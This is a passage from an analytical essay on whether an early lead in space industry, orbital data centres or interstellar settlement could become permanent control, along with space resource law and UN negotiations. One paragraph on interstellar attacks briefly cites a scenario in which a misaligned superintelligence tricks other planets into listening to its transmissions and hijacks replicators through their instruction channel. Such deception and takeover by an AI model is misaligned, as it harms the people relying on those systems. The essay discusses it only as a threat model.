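The toy model supports him. With a one-year lead and e^(t²) growth, the leader's energy use rises a hundredfold in a little over two years, and by then it is about 27 times the size of the follower. With a steady one-year doubling time, the same rise takes nearly seven years and the leader is only twice as large. So the disagreement is mainly about whether growth keeps accelerating. If it does, the leader has largely won before expanding beyond Earth. Otherwise, the two sides may still be close in size when they start to run out of room.

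Stone divides the competition into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Solar System, where the prize is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. If nobody wins that stage either, the contest moves to other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost none.

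In reply to Davidson, Stone agreed that the second stage might not matter much. But growth on Earth must eventually slow, and an actor that had started early in space would then keep growing. Stone expects construction of a swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. The range draws on a 2013 calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines dismantle Mercury over 31 years and extract 99% of the material in the last four. Stone has changed their assumptions in a model that is still unpublished, so outsiders can't check the result.

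Stone estimates that a rival starting four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. A government could afford that, since it is roughly the five-year cost of one large AI data centre. But Stone worries that the rival might be unable to build and launch so much equipment in time, however much it could spend.

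Other commenters doubted that anyone would get a four-year head start. One argued that whoever can build self-replicating industry in space can also build it on Earth, and that every country with the technology would be racing to expand because waiting even a year would be disastrous. Stone replied that a weaker country might choose space while stronger ones were busy competing on Earth, especially if it already had asteroid mines. Another commenter compared the gap between today's technology and a self-replicating asteroid industry to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme and impossible to hide, so rivals would have time to respond if they understood what they were seeing.

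### Whether space favours whoever arrives first

Stone's reply to Davidson is strongest if space gives the first arrival some advantage that Earth does not. Without such an advantage, a country with 60% of world output might get about 60% of the new resources, particularly if its rivals anticipated the move into space. An earlier start helps, but only by as much as the table above suggests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that an industry already in space would hold the high ground, because its rivals would still have to climb out of Earth's gravity. Once rockets are reusable, though, gravity would be only a modest obstacle. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth takes about 17 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity. Rockets use energy much less efficiently, but Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the propellant for SpaceX's Starship at about $900,000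 a launch, or $6 per kilogram of cargo. Most of today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram covers other things, mainly rockets that companies throw away. A latecomer with self-replicating machines would have to launch only the first few. If every new factory needed parts from Earth, gravity would matter more, but the leader would have to launch parts too.

The scarcity of good sites is a better reason to hurry. A few ridges near the Moon's poles are sunlit most of the time and lie close to deposits of ice, but they don't have room for everyone. Sunlight is much harder to use up. An actor that captured 1% of the Sun's output would still leave others more than two billion times what Earth receives. Stone adds that collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out, which could set off a race inwards, limited by how much heat the equipment can withstand. Shading would become decisive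 only once collectors blocked a large share of the Sun's light. Early occupation therefore speeds up the first occupant's growth, whether or not the law recognises its claim, but does not soon shut others out.

Denying others access to orbit could shut them out from the beginning. In the mildest case, a company with the only cheap rocket could refuse to carry its competitors or charge them much more. A government could similarly restrict launch permits. Attacking spacecraft could also block access, either directly or through the debris left behind, but that would be an act of war, so it falls outside the claim that a leader could win without fighting.

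Physical denial would also be a poor choice for a leader that depends on satellites around Earth, because the debris would threaten its own satellites too. Forethought adds that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars while a mass-produced satellite costs a few million, so the owner of a large constellation may be able to replace its losses for less than an attacker spends inflicting them. These restraints would weaken if the leader's industry moved far from Earth and no longer needed supplies from it, because the leader would then lose little by blocking the route for others. The United States declared a moratorium in 2022 on tests of missiles that destroy satellites, but wider negotiations have mostly stalled. Of all the proposed mechanisms, physical denial is the most likely to turn a modest lead into a monopoly, and the one that other countries would have most reason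 to resist by force.

### Orbital data centres as a present-day test

Companies are already planning to move data centres, which use a lot of energy, into orbit. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of them, that runs AI chips on solar power. It sends down data instead of electricity, so it avoids the losses of beaming power to the ground.

A solar panel in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight 90 to 95% of the time. According to Forethought, it receives an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts of sunlight per square metre, compared with 270 to 410 at a good site on Earth, so it is three to five times as productive. *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, gives a factor of eight, which would be about right if the comparison were with a site too cloudy to choose for a large solar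 farm.

Satellites also avoid local objections. Saxena (2026) reported in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November 2026. Satellite industry executives took the votes as an argument for putting data centres in orbit.

#### Launch costs

Forethought estimates that solar power in space would cost the same as continuous off-grid solar power on Earth at a launch price of around $250 per kilogram. At about $50 per kilogram, it would be cheaper than any source now available on the ground. Forethought also compares costs for a whole one-gigawatt data centre over five years.

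| Type of data centre | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

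The break-even price is therefore around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenfold fall. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers cut the equipment's mass by 17% and 54%. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion in every row, which limits how much cheap sunlight can save. The best orbital case is only about 18% cheaper than the best case on Earth. That saving could attract a lot of investment, but it would not make the owner's economy many times larger than a rival's.

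The cost of reaching space depends heavily on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship. Forethought assumes that one costs $90 million to build and carries 150 tonnes when both stages return. If each stage flies ten times, a launch costs about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram. At 25 flights, the cost falls to about $51 per kilogram. SpaceX typically reuses the first stage of its smaller Falcon rocket around 15 times, with a record of 33, but it discards the upper stage. Starship's upper stage has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on the way back, and as of early 2026 SpaceX had not yet flown one twice.

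#### Cooling and broken chips

A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it away. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks lighter panels running at higher temperatures could reach 175 to 360, but nobody has flown such panels at the necessary scale. The consultancy BCG is less optimistic and lists cooling as one of two main bottlenecks, along with maintenance in orbit.

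They seem to agree about the physics. Saxena cites 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt, or about 830 watts per square metre, which is within Forethought's range of 633 to 866. The weight of the panels is uncertain. If the panels don't improve on the 1990s design, Forethought estimates an extra $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. Adding that to the table raises the orbital cost to $38.5 billion, which is more than a grid connection on Earth. At $50 per kilogram the extra cost is $1.7 billion, and orbit remains cheaper. BCG's concern could therefore change which option is cheaper at $100 but probably not at $50.

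Chips also break, and nobody can replace them in orbit. Forethought uses the 9% annual failure rate that Meta observed on the ground, at which a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Will we really put data centers in space*, thought it generous to assume that chips fail no faster in space. The commenter also objected that Forethought writes off the chips over five years both in orbit and on Earth. If they stay useful longer, a data centre on Earth can keep using them after the satellite's life ends. Both objections imply a break-even launch price below $100.

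#### What companies have announced and what they have flown

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports an average of 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite, or 175 gigawatts in total. All the data centres on Earth averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to finish. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced the computing platform for the satellites on 1 December.

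The hardware in orbit is tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with an advanced Nvidia chip in 2025, and Google ran its own processor in orbit in October 2026. A Chinese project has run one of Alibaba's AI models on its twelve orbiting satellites. SpaceX has not launched any Starmind satellites. According to AFP, Elon Musk promised in August that the first would fly in the last quarter of 2027, while Mediasat's *SpaceX отримала дозвіл на запуск мільйона супутників для космічних дата-центрів* (2026) gives the third quarter. Starship has made progress, carrying 26 new Starlink communications satellites to orbit on 28 September and another 26 on 13 November.

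A million satellites would need far more launches than anyone has attempted. In May 2026, federal site approvals limited Starship to 145 launches a year. Forethought estimated that this was enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. At that ratio, 175 gigawatts would take about 50,000 launches. The satellites would last about five years, so SpaceX would then need 10,000 launches a year to replace them.

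Forethought's slow scenario puts about 4 gigawatts of data centres in orbit by the end of 2031, and its fast scenario puts up to 100 gigawatts there by the end of 2030. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity in the decade after. These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first. The newsletter version of Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* suggests that an industrial explosion could speed up the move to orbit, or could delay it if the pressure to grow quickly led countries to burn more oil and gas on Earth. A delay would fit Davidson's view that industry would expand on Earth first.

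Orbital data centres give some support to the idea of a first-mover advantage. Forethought judges competitors to be three to five years behind Starship, and SpaceX also owns an AI company, xAI. SpaceX could use several years as the only cheap heavy launcher to build a business that later rivals would struggle to displace. But people on Earth would still make every satellite, so the constellation could not grow by itself. And 175 gigawatts is less than 1% of the energy humanity already uses. Starmind could make SpaceX very powerful in the market for computing without bringing it close to controlling the Solar System's resources.

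### What research could estimate now

The estimate of the break-even launch price is the easiest to improve. Starcloud's and Google's satellites can show how quickly chips fail in orbit, and a single test flight could measure how much heat a lightweight radiator sheds per kilogram. SpaceX will learn how many times a Starship can fly. Researchers could recalculate the $100 threshold as each result comes in and work out a separate one for mining or manufacturing, where the cost of chips would not dominate.

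Historians of technology could study how long imitation takes. SpaceX's competitors saw it land an orbital rocket booster for the first time in December 2015, but Blue Origin did not land one until November 2025. If the leader's industry doubled every year, a ten-year delay would let it grow about a thousandfold before anyone followed. AI would probably shorten such delays, but comparable figures for chips, robots and satellites would at least show whether assuming a one-year lead is cautious or bold.

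The doubling time of off-world industry matters most and is the hardest to estimate. It depends largely on the share of each new factory that has to come from Earth. If that share is 5% by mass, and 10,000 Starship flights a year deliver 1.5 million tonnes of parts, off-world industry could add at most 30 million tonnes a year. If all of that were solar panels like those Forethought describes for the newest Starlink satellites, it would add about 2.7 trillion watts a year, and matching humanity's present energy use would take more than seven years. Growth would be linear, with the same amount added every year. For off-world industry to keep doubling, either launches would have to double with it or the share from Earth would have to keep falling. Engineers could start working on reducing that share now by listing the parts of a solar-panel factory and asking which ones a plant on the Moon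 or an asteroid could make from local material.

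## Whether other star systems could be settled early and held for good

Off-world industry that kept doubling would eventually run out of room around the Sun. MacAskill and Moorhouse think its owners could settle other stars, and even other galaxies, soon after the first industry appears in space, and that whoever arrived first might keep what they took indefinitely. A short race could then decide who owns almost everything humanity will ever be able to reach. The argument rests on three claims, any of which could be false:

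1. Settlement becomes feasible soon after large off-world industry exists.
2. Whoever reaches a star system first can hold it.
3. The first division of the stars therefore lasts, despite trade, mergers and changes in what the settlers want.

### How little energy the launches would take

Most of the case for feasibility comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, and asked how hard it would be for humans to send probes to every reachable galaxy. They allowed any technology that known physics permits, assuming that people can eventually copy whatever nature does and that any task can be automated.

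Their probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself from local rock and sunlight. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and would have taken 500 years to copy itself, and they treat that weight as an upper limit. In their main case, the replicator weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns.

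In their plan, the Dyson swarm built from Mercury powers the launches. Each probe flies straight to its galaxy, where its replicator builds another swarm and sends probes to the stars around it. This puts nearly every reachable star only two or three generations of replicators from home. The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away at an increasing rate, so faster probes can reach more of them.

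MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler version, in which ten billion 1 kg probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, one to each galaxy they think is within reach. Each probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 7.1. That comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per probe and 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules for all of them. At perfect efficiency, launching them would take roughly 15 seconds of the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity would need nearly nine million years to use that much energy at today's rate.

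Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the launcher transfers half of that to the probes. Their plan also includes spare probes and, in most cases, rockets for braking.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per probe | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
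| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The fusion case gives the paper its title. With the 500-tonne replicator, the times range from about 750 to 11,400 years.

### What the 15 seconds leave out

A 1 kg probe without a rocket can't stop at a nearby star. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest such probes for the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would have removed much of their speed relative to the destination. Probes to closer destinations must carry fuel to brake, and the amount rises exponentially with speed. A fission rocket that brakes from half the speed of light needs a launch mass about a million times that of its cargo, so a 30-gram cargo needs a 35-tonne probe. To brake from 99% of the speed of light, the probe would have to outweigh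 Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumption about fission efficiency may be their least conservative. If the rocket got half as much energy from its uranium, the probe would weigh about 300 times as much. To be cautious, they left out magnetic sails, which might brake a probe with almost no fuel.

Dust is the other weak point they name. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. They assume that a probe survives hits from anything smaller and folds itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. About one probe in 31 would then survive the longest journeys, so they allow 40 for each of the farthest galaxies. Survival falls exponentially as dust increases, and with ten times as much dust, each of those galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes.

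The narrow cross-section is also implausible for the heavier designs. To keep it, a 1 kg probe as dense as water would have to be ten metres long, and 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod 18 kilometres long. Heavy probes would need a shield instead. Space inside the Milky Way is dustier still, so Armstrong and Sandberg think launches to other galaxies may have to start from staging posts roughly ten thousand light-years outside it. Reaching those posts would take about ten thousand years or more.

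The launcher would also be enormous. To reach 99% of light speed while accelerating at a million times Earth's gravity, probes would need a straight track about 55 million kilometres long, more than a third of the distance to the Sun. A laser could push probes without a track, but it would have to stay focused on them over vast distances.

Finally, the replicator has to work when it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the ten nearest star systems about a decade away at 99% of light speed, and most reachable galaxies 30 billion years away. A factory on the Moon is still useful if it imports 5% of its parts from Earth, but nobody could send missing parts to a replicator at another star, only information. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that the replicator could build radio telescopes to receive instructions, so its designers could keep improving its software after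 launch.

### How soon settlement could begin

Reaching the nearest stars would take much less energy than reaching other galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, the same fission rocket could deliver a 30-gram replicator with a launch mass of under 400 grams. A one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy in about four days, even if the launcher wasted half of it. The probe would reach the nearest star in about 43 years. Launching a 500-tonne replicator would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about nine years.

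So the timing depends mainly on when someone can build a small, fully self-sufficient replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that self-replicating machines and AI would arrive within the next few millennia. They expected the launches to take only decades after that, but did not predict that the technology would arrive soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse's "soon" therefore depends on a technology explosion.

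Off-world industry and interstellar settlement may arrive close together, because a machine that can rebuild industry from an asteroid at another star can also do it in the Solar System. But large industry could exist in the Solar System for a long time while still importing chips from Earth, and industry that depends on those imports couldn't settle other star systems.

### Whether the first to launch would be the first to arrive

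MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nothing can travel faster than light, so a first mover could start settling space before anyone could intercept it. This head start protects only probes that travel close to light speed. If one country launches a probe at half the speed of light and a rival launches one a year later at 99%, the rival's probe passes the first about one light-year out, well short of the nearest star. If the first probe also travels at 99%, a rival probe launched a year later at 99.9% catches up after about 110 light-years.

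A faster probe launched later could overtake earlier ones, but it would also have to stop at its destination, which could require antimatter or a sail that nobody has built. Still, technology would be improving quickly during an intelligence explosion, so later probes might arrive first and occupy the destinations, and a lead in propulsion could matter more than an early launch.

### Whether the first to arrive could hold a star system

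Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems appear to be defence-dominant, though they know of no standard work on the question and note that popular fiction tends to favour the attacker. Their main reason is distance, which makes attacks more difficult and leaves less to fight over because trade and communication are slow. They compare this to South America, where some scholars think difficult terrain helped keep wars between states rare. They also suggest that a defender could surround its star with dust, which would destroy attackers travelling at close to light speed.

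The rocket calculations partly support this. An attacker has to stop at a star system to take it over. The fission rocket would need a launch mass of about a million tonnes for each tonne of weapons it carried at half the speed of light and then slowed to a stop, while the defender's weapons are already in place. This ratio favours the defender but doesn't rule out an attack, because a complete Dyson swarm could supply the launch energy in under a second.

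The attacker also faces a tradeoff, because faster probes give the defender less warning but are much more vulnerable to dust. Light from a launch ten light-years away would arrive ten years before a probe travelling at half the speed of light, giving a watchful defender time to prepare. At 99% of light speed, the warning would be only 37 days. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for what a small probe can survive, about 20 trillion tonnes of fine dust could form a shell as wide as Earth's orbit that would stop more than 99% of such probes. An asteroid 25 kilometres across contains that much material. The attacker could respond by sending a disposable shield ahead, which Armstrong and Sandberg suggest for settlement probes.

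These advantages shrink if the attacker only wants to destroy. It then doesn't need to brake, and a 1 kg object at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Habitats and solar collectors scattered across a system would be harder to hit than a planet, which can't dodge. But if the attacker did wreck them, it could then send a settlement probe and take the star. Defence dominance is therefore more plausible for a civilisation that has spread throughout its system than for a replicator that has just landed.

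An attacker might need only signals, which travel at light speed, pass through interstellar dust and take few resources to send. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, considers a misaligned superintelligence that tricks other planets into listening to its transmissions. Some settlements might survive by cutting off communication. A replicator designed to take instructions by radio would be especially exposed, because an attacker could take control through the same channel its makers use to correct mistakes.

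#### Weapons that spread

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settlement would multiply the sources of catastrophe. Stone lists disasters that could spread through a galaxy, including hostile self-replicating machines and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would expand at light speed and destroy all matter in its path. Stone guesses a 50% chance that it is possible. Nobody would see it coming, and an attacker that didn't care about its own survival might trigger it deliberately.

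The argument depends on small risks adding up. Suppose a billion settled systems each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of setting off such a disaster. The chance that at least one has done so passes 50% after about 700 years. This calculation assumes that the settlements are independent and that the risk never falls. Settlements founded by identical probes might share safeguards, but they might also share flaws. A commenter on Stone's post thought that most of the listed disasters either could be defended against or required doubtful physics.

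Policing from a distance wouldn't help much. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, and might prefer to strengthen their own defences. The paper's alternative is to send superintelligent surveillance with each probe.

In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone suggests that fundamental physics may favour defence. This is consistent with the earlier warning, because settlements could be nearly impossible to conquer and still be vulnerable to a disaster from which nobody gains. Such a disaster would end the first allocation without a rival taking over.

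### Whether trade, mergers or new values would undo the first division

If settlers can hold their stars, Forethought expects the final distribution of stars to depend heavily on the initial one, even if people later trade or give some away. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes almost four billion kilowatt-hours, not counting any fuel for braking, so settlements would mostly trade information or rights over stars rather than physical goods. Such deals could make everyone better off, but a group that started with 1% of the stars would have much less to offer than one that started with half. A voluntary merger would probably reflect the same difference in bargaining power. A large holder would give most of its stars away only if it wanted to.

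It is less clear who would first hold a settled system. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System*, argues that no government in the Solar System could rule settlements beyond the closest handful of stars. A government that founded a colony would lose direct control of the colony's resources, so it might prefer to have machines bring material home. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines the physical limits on sovereignty over other stars and states' legal duty to oversee private missions. A country that launched 60% of the probes would therefore have a lasting 60% share only if the settlers, or the AI aboard, kept serving its aims.

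Those aims could drift. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a species that spreads by short hops will evolve to expand rapidly, with no concern for saving resources, because the colonies that expand fastest found the most new ones. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their plan leaves few generations in which this could happen. Their reply covers only the expansion itself, and settlers would have billions of years to change afterwards.

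Competition could drive some of that change. In a talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a future in which extreme competition eliminates everything inefficient, possibly including consciousness. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three conditions that could stop such pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. If defence is easy enough, a settlement can keep its art and leisure without fear that a more ruthless neighbour will conquer it. Its values could still change through reflection or error, unless its founders found a way to lock them in.

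If one group took most of the stars and its descendants drifted apart into a thousand rival cultures, the groups that had arrived too late would still own very little. The first allocation could permanently determine who was left out while having much less influence over what the winners' descendants did.

### Whether the contest would be over before anyone left

In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone expects the contest to be decided on Earth or in the Solar System. Stone considers reaching the interstellar stage without a clear winner a failure in itself, because it would bring conflict, wasted resources and the galactic disasters described above. In a comment, Stone acknowledges that only a minority may agree that the interstellar stage matters little, and that MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to think races to other stars are important.

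Stone is probably right that only an actor with access to much of the Sun's output could quickly send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. If several powers shared that output, their shares of launch capacity would largely determine their shares of the stars.

But a small probe to a nearby star might need only a replicator, a launcher and a few days of a power station's output. A group that dominated the Solar System early would therefore keep the stars for itself only if it prevented every such launch. This is one reason to agree on rules for missions beyond the Solar System before anyone can launch them. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to try to escape a dominant power, and note that the fastest could aim for distant galaxies, where nobody could catch them. They suggest that the dominant power might fill the universe with "police probes" first, even if it had no other use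 for the space.

### What physics and modelling could settle now

Astronomers could better estimate the density of dust in space, which determines how fast probes can travel and how well a dust shield would work. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for intergalactic dust comes from a study of one distant quasar, whose X-rays showed no sign of the halo that more dust would have produced. Engineers could test how small a self-sufficient replicator can be by building parts of one from simulated asteroid rock.

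Modellers could calculate the resources an attacker and a defender would each need at different distances and speeds, with separate results for capturing a system and for destroying it. They could build on *Hunters in the dark* (listed with an 80,000 Hours podcast), Sandberg and Armstrong's game-theory analysis of probes that hunt other civilisations. Stone proposes working out how much energy each galactic disaster would require. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy output of a hundred stars, far fewer actors could threaten it than if it took the output of one.

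None of this would cover weapons that nobody has thought of. Stone assumes that their list contains less than half of the disasters that could destroy a galactic civilisation. Forethought expects that defence dominance between stars could last, but also notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them. The first allocation would last indefinitely only if defence stayed ahead until there were no important weapons left to invent, and we can't tell from present-day physics when that would be.

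## Who may own resources in space, and how they could be allocated

Governments will have to decide who owns the ice and metal that companies mine from the Moon and the asteroids long before anyone could fight over another star. The basic rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Its negotiators mainly wanted to stop the Cold War rivals from claiming territory or stationing nuclear weapons in space, and they left open what should happen when someone starts mining.

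### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves every state free to explore and use space, but requires it to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article II bans "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means".

The Outer Space Treaty bars governments from annexing territory in space. Some people have argued that a company could still claim land there, since the ban mentions only nations, but few lawyers accept this. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A company's title to land would also be of little use unless some state's courts upheld it, and by upholding it, that state would arguably be appropriating the land.

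Material that someone has already extracted is a harder case. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. They add that the freedom to use space would mean little if astronauts could not burn fuel they had made from lunar ice. Past practice also supports their view, since the United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three specks of Soviet Moon rock for more than $400,000. Opponents reply that Article II also rules out appropriation by use, and that one company's profit does not obviously benefit all countries. They compare mining in space instead to mining the deep seabed, where a company needs an international licence to pick up loose nodules.

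The fishing comparison weakens as the scale of extraction grows. A fishing fleet takes fish and leaves the sea, but a company that processed a whole asteroid would leave nothing behind, and so would in effect have appropriated a celestial body. Nobody has to settle whether that is allowed before mining a few tonnes of lunar ice, but an industry that doubled every year or two would soon reach the scale at which it matters.

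Governments also disagree about whether space is a "global commons". The European Union called it one in a statement to the UN's disarmament conference, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2020 rejects the term.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state that expects its activity to interfere harmfully with another state's must consult that state first, but does not need its agreement. The treaty provides no court to decide whether a state has shown due regard.

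### Why so few states joined the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have gone further. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, as seabed negotiators did with the ocean floor, and bars anyone from owning them while they are still in the ground. Its members promised to set up an international regime, once mining was about to become feasible, to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had helped explore the Moon.

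Fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement, and none of them has put a person into orbit with its own rocket. The United States never signed it, partly because American campaigners for space settlement lobbied against it. Countries that joined had to accept a regime before anyone knew its terms. Companies would have had to invest without knowing how much of their profit they could keep, and the few states able to mine would have had to negotiate that share with a majority of states that could not mine. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, less than two years after signing the rival Artemis Accords.

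### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015, without waiting for an international agreement, the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. It allows American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the space resources they obtain, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space* (Yap, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) lists similar laws in Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. According to 80,000 Hours, the Emirati law also covers foreign firms with a subsidiary in the country.

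A national law can gradually shift the accepted meaning of a treaty if other states go along with it, because lawyers take later practice into account when they interpret treaties. No parliament can decide that meaning for other countries on its own.

The Artemis Accords gave the American interpretation many more supporters. The United States and seven partners launched them in 2020 as a non-binding political commitment. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. More than 60 countries had joined by February 2026, according to *الإمارات تقود فريق الخبراء الدولي المعني بالوعي بالحالة الفضائية* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. China and Russia have not joined and are planning a lunar base with its own rules.

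Under the accords, a country working on the Moon can announce a safety zone, an area where other people's activities could cause harmful interference. It should base the zone's size on accepted engineering principles, respect others' freedom of access and end the zone when the work ends. Such zones make sense because a landing can damage equipment nearby. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from an old American probe in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the probe with lunar dust.

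But a mine might operate for decades, and a zone a few kilometres wide could cover a whole sunlit ridge near the Moon's pole. The operator would then have the only usable site without owning any of the land. Members of the accords worked through cases of lunar missions coming too close together and competing for resources at a 2025 exercise in Abu Dhabi, according to WAM.

### Where the UN talks stand in late 2026

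The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to write rules that all its members can accept. It formed a working group on space resources in 2022 with a five-year mandate that covers possible new international instruments, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024). In March 2025, the group's vice-chair presented COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). As the title suggests, the principles would not be binding.

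The most important clause concerns ownership. An updated draft from October 2025 included a possible provision, worded almost the same as in the Artemis Accords, that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this clause among four proposals on which members had not reached a common understanding. If the clause survives, the American interpretation will have the support of a committee that includes China and Russia.

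In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said that members would receive a consolidated draft by early September. They would then hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September, to try to reach consensus by 2027, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Plans for UNISPACE IV, a large conference that would be the fourth UN conference on space since 1968 and would mark the treaty's sixtieth anniversary, have gone less well. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, from May 2025, lists space resources among the topics and 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates. The UN's deputy secretary-general said that year that the conference "could shape the next 60 years of global space governance", according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office.

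In June 2026 COPUOS still could not agree to hold the conference proposed for July 2027. The chair suggested a silence procedure, in which a decision passes unless someone objects by a deadline, with the result going to the General Assembly in the autumn (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting*, 2026). Russia backed this plan and China restated its support for the conference. Even if nobody objected, the organisers would have less than a year to prepare. Austria has offered a significant sum as host, but Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, expects a funding shortfall that other countries would have to cover.

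Martinez, who attended for the Secure World Foundation, describes a committee that struggles to agree on much simpler things. All 110 member states have to accept every decision. The United States objects to the term "developing countries", and China insists on keeping it. A shortage of UN money shortened the June session by a day, and some translated documents arrived only on the last afternoon. The members failed to adopt a report on the meeting, so they left without an agreed agenda for 2027.

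This record is a fair test of what MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, which was major new agreements on space by around 2027. They also reported talk of drafting a major new treaty within a couple of years. The civil servants they corresponded with may have described the mood accurately, but the UN's resource talks have produced only a draft of voluntary principles. In a statement of 23 October, China's government called for a legal instrument on arms control in space but took no position on who owns extracted material (Xinhua, *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance*, 2026).

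A treaty on resources by 2027 now looks very unlikely. Agreement on the principles is still possible and could lead to a treaty later, as the UN's non-binding 1963 declaration on space led to the 1967 treaty. A delay would leave more time to influence the rules than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed, which weakens their case for urgency.

### Who gains under each allocation rule

Even if every government agreed that companies may own what they extract, someone would still have to decide who may mine where. To compare the options, suppose the Moon has 100 good sites. Each earns $10 billion over its lifetime after all costs except transport. Transport costs the carrier $2 billion per site, so a site is worth $8 billion to anyone with their own rockets.

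The leading country has 80% of the world's launch capacity and 5% of its people. A rival has 15% of the capacity and 20% of the people, and everyone else has 5% of the capacity and 75% of the people. Together, the three groups can develop all 100 sites at once.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
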